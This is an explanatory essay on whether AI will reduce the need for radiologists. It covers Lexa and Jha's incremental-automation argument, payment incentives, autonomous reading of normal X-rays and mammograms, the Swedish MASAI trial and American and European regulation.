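The Wharton essay ended with the prediction that algorithms would one day do wonders for patients "without stealing anyone's job". In February 2021 Jha and Frank Lexa, a radiologist in Pittsburgh, argued nearly the opposite in the American Journal of Roentgenology. The journal ran their article as the counterpoint to a more hopeful one by Randy Miles and Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital, so Lexa and Jha were arguing one side.

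Lexa and Jha's argument, as summarised by Ridley, in *AI for image interpretation*, begins with AI taking over the dullest 10% of the work and acting as a second reader that catches misses, which radiologists would welcome. But they argue that software that can do 10% of the job will in time do 20%, then 30% and 40%, in "a slow incremental takeover". Nobody has to be dismissed for this to happen. If AI did half of the work, independent radiologists would have no incentive to hire colleagues, and corporate employers would conclude that they needed fewer radiologists. Lexa and Jha expected corporate radiology companies, hospitals that employ their radiologists, and teleradiology firms, whose radiologists read scans remotely, to adopt AI first.

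How far this reduces hiring depends on how many scans doctors order. If AI does a share *a* of the work on each scan, the number of scans must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) to keep the same number of radiologists busy. At 10%, that means 11% more scans, which is a few years of ordinary growth. At 20% it means 25% more, at 40% 67% more, and at 50% twice as many. Growth in scans can therefore offset the early stages of automation much more easily than the later ones, which fits Lexa and Jha's remark that many radiologists "will barely notice the change".

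The step from 10% to 40% is the weakest. Reading took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study that Mousa cites, so software that did all the reading and nothing else would replace only about that share of their work. This limit protects teleradiologists, whose job is nearly all reading, much less than hospital radiologists who also teach, do procedures and advise other doctors.

Miles and Lehman agreed that AI would take over some reading of scans, and even proposed that it handle low-risk ones with no human reader. But they thought radiologists would use the time saved for image-guided procedures, consultations with patients, conferences with other doctors and teaching. They also expected radiologists to be less tired and make fewer mistakes, and hoped autonomous AI would reach patients in places with few radiologists.

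Lexa and Jha also wanted radiologists to do more of that work. The disagreement is about what happens to an hour that AI frees up, and a radiologist's employer may have more say in that than the radiologist. Conversations usually don't earn fees as procedures do, so a practice paid by the scan has a reason to fill the hour with more scans. An employer with a fixed workload has a reason to pay for fewer hours. Miles and Lehman's outcome would require somebody to pay for consultation.

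### When faster reading leads to more scans

So far, employers have wanted more radiologists. Synthesis Health's company blog post *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* reports that American hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than in 2025, and filled 97.6% of them. Mousa notes that radiologists' average income rose by over 48% from 2015 to 2025.

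She suggests that greater efficiency can raise demand, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Her example is the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Across digitised departments, the typical wait for a report on an emergency patient's X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38. No radiologists lost their jobs, because doctors who could get results sooner ordered more scans. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

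A 98% rise in productivity means that each CT takes about half as much of a radiologist's time, which is the 50% scenario that worried Lexa and Jha. The precedent is a serious but incomplete answer to their worry. Radiologists still had to read every digital scan, so more scans meant more work for them. That would not necessarily be true if AI read some scans alone. Another 60% rise is also not assured, since the economists who doubt the shortage argue that use of imaging later declined.

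*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* takes a position between that of Mousa and Lexa and that of Jha. It predicts that job losses are unlikely within five years and that the need for radiologists will keep growing, but more slowly. An incremental takeover would also begin with slower growth, so the current figures cannot rule one out.

### Who keeps the savings

In April 2026, Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* reported that Mitchell Katz's hospital system in New York could soon replace some of its radiologists. If AI earns no fee of its own, the hospital recovers the cost only by spending less on radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists* reported that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department and once worked under Katz's deputy there, called Katz's suggestion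 unrealistic and unhelpful.

The argument doesn't hold for all AI, since plaque analysis earns a fee and faster MRI scanners bring in more patients. It is stronger for software that reads images. Molwitz told RSNA that cost savings are most likely when AI replaces scarce staff or reduces follow-up imaging. But replacing some of the work may save more than replacing all of it. HealthManagement's *Cost-Efficient Mammography* describes a 2025 *Nature Communications* study by Ahsen, Ayvaci, Mookerjee and colleagues. The cheapest approach in most of the study's scenarios was to give routine mammograms to AI and leave the complex ones to radiologists.

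Because of the shortage, a hospital can save in this way without dismissing anyone. A hospital with three unfilled posts could buy AI and stop advertising two of them. Imaging Technology News reports MedScout's finding that hospitals are buying AI to add capacity rather than to replace radiologists, but over several years it could be hard to tell one from the other.

Even with equally accurate software, a hospital's incentive to let AI read scans alone depends on how the hospital is paid. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading a scan brings in $50, the radiologist's time costs $40 and the software costs $5. Under fee-for-service, where the insurer pays for each scan a physician reads, the hospital makes $10 per scan without AI. If AI reads the scan alone, the hospital gets no fee and still pays for the software, so it loses $5. If the insurer instead pays one fixed sum for the patient's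 whole treatment, whoever reads the scan, removing the radiologist saves the hospital $35 per scan without reducing its income, before accounting for the risk of a lawsuit.

Fee-for-service delays replacement, but it does not protect radiologists' income. For 2026, Medicare cut the relative value units for doctors' work by 2.5% on most services that are not paid by time, because it assumes doctors become more efficient. AuntMinnie's *Imaging societies sound off on CMS MPFS final rule for 2026* reports Medicare's estimate that the year's changes would cost radiology 2% overall. Medicare will apply an efficiency adjustment every three years, according to the American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026). If it were 2.5% each time, four rounds would lower the units by nearly 10%. The cut applies whether or not a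 practice uses AI, so a group that reads no faster will earn less, and AI that saves time becomes more attractive.

Employers stand to gain most where they pay radiologists a salary. AuntMinnie observed that AI sold mainly on saving time appeals most to such employers. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Who will get rich out of radiology AI?*, Ruthven and Agten argue that the profits will go to employers, vendors and private equity firms rather than to employed radiologists. They advise some of these radiologists to seek a share in a practice. Partners in an independent group are better placed because they keep the extra fees if AI lets the group read more scans.

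Other specialties could also gain. Lexa and Jha gave the example of a neurology group that receives a bundled payment, a single sum that covers all the care for a condition. With AI, the neurologists could interpret brain scans themselves and avoid paying a radiologist. Medicare requires a licensed physician to do the final read, and a neurologist qualifies. In 2020, Isidro and Jha had similarly advised AI companies that could not win over radiologists to adapt their products, for the time being, for doctors in other fields.

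## When a radiologist could stop checking the AI

The threat of lawsuits and Medicare's fee rules both give radiologists a reason to keep reading scans that AI has already read. Jha thinks this wastes much of what AI could offer. In May 2024 he told the Associated Press that AI-assisted radiology is like driving with someone who looks over your shoulder and constantly points out everything on the road. Perrone (2024), in *Some of the AI techniques are so good*, quotes his alternative: "If you want to help me drive then you take over the driving."

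Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose a radiologist has 100 chest X-rays to read, and each takes her 2 minutes.

| | Films she reads | Time per film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 2 min | 200 min |
| AI comments on every film and she checks the comments | 100 | 2 min 20 s | 233 min |
| AI clears 40 normal films and she reads the rest with its comments | 60 | 2 min 20 s | 140 min |

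AI saves her an hour in the last case, but only because nobody reads 40 of the films. If the AI missed something on one of those films, no doctor could testify to having looked at it. AI could also help her read faster, but it would have to take more than 20 seconds off each film to save her time.

The example overstates the time AI saves, because normal films are usually quicker to read. If the 40 normal films take 1 minute each and the other 60 take 2 minutes 40 seconds, the total without AI is still 200 minutes, but clearing the normal films only reduces it to 180. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a radiologist left with only the difficult films may tire sooner and make more mistakes.

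Jha had made a similar argument in *Algorithms at the Gate*, published in JAMA in 2023. He wrote that AI and radiologists checking each other's work may not reduce the total labour. He expected radiologists, who already hedge a lot in their reports, to hedge more once they knew that AI might find something they had missed. He also doubted that any time saved would make their work more pleasant, and thought the more likely result was "fewer radiologists working more efficiently but just as intensely".

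He discussed automation again in a 2025 podcast from RSNA. In his 2026 interview for Pushkin, he explained why a successful model would need to be "nearly perfect".

### What "nearly perfect" would mean

The sensitivity of software that sorts X-rays is the share of abnormal films it catches, and its specificity is the share of normal films it correctly clears. A hospital can usually raise one only by lowering the other. Nash and colleagues report that some programs reach sensitivities above 99% when developers tune them to work alone, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. A radiologist would still have to read 33% to 72% of the normal films.

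The figure of 40 films in the example looks optimistic. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, 29% of the films were normal and the AI could safely identify about half of those, which would cut the work of reporting chest X-rays by 15%. If AI clears 15 of the 100 films and the radiologist spends 2 minutes 20 seconds on each of the others, she needs 198 minutes, so she saves almost no time. She would save more by turning off the AI's comments on the films she reads, which would bring the total down to 170 minutes.

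Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, a vendor's case study of Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, reports a higher sensitivity of 99.9%. That figure comes from tests on about 20,000 chest X-rays, in which the company's ChestLink program could clear 15–20% of the films. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and roughly half are abnormal. If ChestLink missed 0.1% of the abnormal ones, about 12 patients a year would receive a false all-clear that no doctor had checked. At a sensitivity of 99%, about 115 patients would.

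Human radiologists also make mistakes, in 3–5% of diagnostic images on average, according to Knowable Magazine. Both versions of the AI look good by that standard. Nash and colleagues ask only that autonomous AI do no worse than the Royal College of Radiologists' reporting standards, but Jha sets a higher bar.

A good reason for a higher bar is that AI and radiologists tend to miss different things. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford gave Knowable the example of AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.5%, and removing the radiologist would raise that to 5%. In practice the radiologist adds less than this, because people defer to the AI. Knowable describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing a wrong AI prediction. Jha suspects that inexperienced radiologists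 would be especially bad at ignoring false alarms.

### Jha's technical objections

In a 2024 editorial in the National Medical Journal of India, Jha objected that companies train each algorithm to detect one finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung, and that each "one trick pony" needs its own FDA approval. Radiologists mostly read the film as a whole and recognise conditions such as heart failure from several signs together.

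This objection has weakened since he wrote. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that the FDA has cleared a program that detects lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities. Its developer derived it from a foundation model, a large model that is trained on many images and can be adapted to different tasks. Other companies have built models that draft the whole report.

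These models are not yet reliable enough to use without a radiologist checking them. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of them, told STAT that they are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and that they still sometimes invent findings, although some models are much better than others. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, also explains that such models are difficult to test because a draft report could mention any of thousands of findings, with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier scans, and no company can run a separate trial for each. According to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, Stanford researchers found that AI imaging tools can make up diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. A radiologist who looked at the film might catch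 such a mistake, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

Jha also thinks that clearing normal films is harder than it sounds. A patient with a normal X-ray may still be ill, so somebody has to consider the symptoms too. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT even if the X-ray is normal. They add that researchers have not agreed on what "normal" means, and that only some studies count harmless old changes as normal.

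The editorial raises two further objections to AI that detects more than people can. Jha asks how anyone would know that AI is right when it reports an early cancer no radiologist can see, especially when even its developers cannot explain how it reached the answer. Doctors can often find out later, from a biopsy or from what happens to the patient, so the problem is more that confirmation takes time than that it is impossible. He also worries about overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient. Biopsies do not help here, because a harmless cancer is still a cancer under the microscope. AI could therefore score very well against biopsy results while leading to more unnecessary treatment.

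### The third umpire

Jha's proposal for dividing the work comes from cricket. Umpires on the field make most decisions and occasionally refer one to a third umpire, who has replays and other technology and whose decision is final. Jha wants radiologists to become the third umpire for AI, integrating information from many sources and seeing what AI cannot.

He supports this with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern formal systems (sets of axioms with rules for proving statements from them). The first theorem is that any consistent system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Jha concludes that AI cannot see itself from outside, and that people must supply that outside view.

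Gödel's theorems do not support that conclusion. A program that reads X-rays estimates whether a patient has a disease, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong by following up the patients. The theorems do not limit how accurate it can be. They also do not show that humans have a special ability to see what a program misses, and a second program with different training might also do the checking. But an AI's own confidence is still poor evidence that it is right.

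The cricket comparison is also hard to reconcile with Jha's other views. A third umpire is useful partly because he is rarely needed. If radiologists played that role, they would see only the scans referred to them, and AI would report the rest without a radiologist reading them. But Jha ends the editorial by comparing AI to Dr Watson, "always respected, often overruled", and radiologists would have to look at many scans to overrule AI often.

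A hospital can also use AI to check radiologists' reports. Leiden uses a second Oxipit program that compares finished reports with the AI's findings and flags disagreements. It has led radiologists to reassess several cases, including a missed lung nodule and some subtle fractures. The check takes up radiologists' time only when it flags a disagreement, but it does not reduce the number of films they have to read.

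### Unread scans in Europe

If rules are what keep radiologists reading every scan, hospitals should behave differently where the rules differ. In 2022, Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in the European Union, for reporting normal chest X-rays on its own. Sectra, which now owns Oxipit, describes the program on its product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, as signing off normal studies without a radiologist.

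Leiden has not used it that way. According to Oxipit's case study, Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act require a physician to validate the result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. A chest X-ray takes 3–4 minutes to read there, and the hospital does 80 to 100 a day, so leaving 15–20% unread could save roughly 36 to 80 minutes daily. Nash and colleagues explain that Britain's rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the final report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal for now. These cases support Jha's argument well, because the software already has approval to work alone, but the law on who may report a scan still prevents it.

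Patients may not want those laws to change. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

Breast screening may be a better place to start because a much larger share of the images are normal, about 97% according to Vara, a Berlin company. In September 2026, Vara announced that it had obtained the first CE mark for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The mark covers only organised screening, so a radiologist still reads the mammograms of women with symptoms. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software, so it provides little evidence about how safe it is to leave mammograms unread.

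### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 105,000 Swedish women. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI in MASAI sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped the radiologists read them.

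About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Nearly all of that reduction comes from dropping the second reader. Reading 100 examinations twice takes 200 readings, while reading 90 once and 10 twice takes 110, or 45% fewer. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader. An American hospital that uses one radiologist per mammogram has no second reader to remove, so it could not reduce its workload in the same way.

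The trial's final results came out in January 2026. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer* (2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant, though some headlines called it a 12% reduction. The trial showed that AI with fewer readings was no worse than double reading.

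It also gives some reason to take Jha's worry about overdiagnosis seriously. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 compared with 5.0), while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening would probably have caught some of the other extra cancers anyway, though catching them earlier may help. Some may never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these two groups.

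Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told the Associated Press that a radiologist should still make the final diagnosis in every case, because a cancer missed by an automated system would badly damage patients' trust.

### India and China

Jha has travelled to India to see AI screen X-rays for tuberculosis. He argues in the JAMA article that poorer countries use AI for this partly because they have so few radiologists. Many patients in these countries would otherwise wait a long time for a reading or never get one, so AI can be worth using even when it is far from perfect.

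Some of Jha's technical objections also don't apply to tuberculosis. The software looks for one disease, and a laboratory test of sputum can check a positive result within days. The danger is that software built to find tuberculosis could overlook something else on the X-ray, such as a tumour.

The hardest case for Jha is iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 check-up centres. After introducing AI, it cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading up to 8 million images a year. Gong, Li and Liu (2026) report in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* that AI reads each scan first and marks suspicious areas, but a radiologist still reads the whole scan afterwards. iKang estimates that reading time fell by about half. In the invented example, 100 films would then take 100 minutes, which saves more time than leaving 40 of them unread.

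Halving the reading time would by itself reduce the number of radiologists needed from 400 to 200. The rest of the cut probably came from reorganisation. iKang moved most reading from its branches to 16 regional centres, kept mainly its more experienced radiologists, and paid them bonuses for extra reading. Each radiologist now handles about 50,000 images a year instead of 20,000.

The figures come from iKang itself, and its customers are mostly employees having annual check-ups, whose scans are probably easier to read than those of hospital patients. Still, iKang is a serious counterexample to the claim that AI must work alone to save labour. It fits better with Jha's prediction that AI would leave fewer radiologists working just as intensely.

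### American rules and Katz's proposal

The FDA does not oppose autonomous AI in principle. It has authorised LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* describes LumineticsCore as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. In radiology, however, every program the FDA had cleared by May 2024 required a human, and Seth wrote in 2026 that current systems were approved only to support a clinician's decisions.

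In April 2026 the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The petition argued that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. The FDA disagreed, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A doctor looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, and may learn of an error only after a misdiagnosis. This casts doubt on how much protection a radiologist's check provides. But since the FDA insists on reviewing software that radiologists supervise, it is unlikely to be more lenient with software that runs unsupervised.

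The FDA has been more encouraging about AI that drafts reports. It gave "breakthrough" status to products from Cognita and Aidoc in the first half of 2026, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for a third company's product in November. Breakthrough status brings more regular contact with the agency and faster review, but does not allow a company to sell the product. A radiologist would still review each draft. Elad Walach, who runs Aidoc, told STAT that the accuracy needed to make the drafts worthwhile is "very, very high", because a radiologist who does not trust a draft gains nothing from it.

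Mitchell Katz proposed going much further in March 2026, when he said that New York's public hospitals could replace many radiologists. Radiology Business reports that he asked other hospital chiefs at a forum whether there was any reason not to push for changes to New York state rules so that AI could read images "without a radiologist". Radiologists would then look only at the images that AI had flagged as abnormal, as in the last row of the invented example. Katz expected this to bring "major savings" and give more women access to breast screening.

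David Lubarsky, who runs a neighbouring hospital network, told the forum that the AI his network uses is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 when it gives a negative result for a woman who is not at high risk. In the Swedish trial, 17.6 per 10,000 women who had standard double reading developed interval cancers. Lubarsky's figure is so much lower that it is hard to interpret without knowing how long the hospitals followed the women. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. A trial that left low-risk mammograms unread and followed the women for several years could show who is closer to the truth.

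Katz is right that regulation stands in his way, but New York's rules are only some of the regulations he faces. If the state changed them, he would still need a product that the FDA had cleared to work alone, and Medicare would still pay only for a physician's final read. Radiologists also helped keep the federal rules strict. After the FDA held a workshop on autonomous AI in 2020, professional groups wrote to the agency that it was "premature" even to consider approving such systems.

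A regulator could also let doctors withdraw gradually. For example, a radiologist might approve every AI report at first, later review reports only after the AI had issued them, and finally check just a sample. Nash and colleagues suggest something like the last stage for chest X-rays, with radiologists reading a random selection of the films that AI has cleared.

The sample would have to be large. If radiologists reviewed 500 cleared films and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 films was wrongly cleared, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 cleared films without finding a mistake. At the rate ChestLink could clear films in Leiden, it would take eight to ten months to collect that many.
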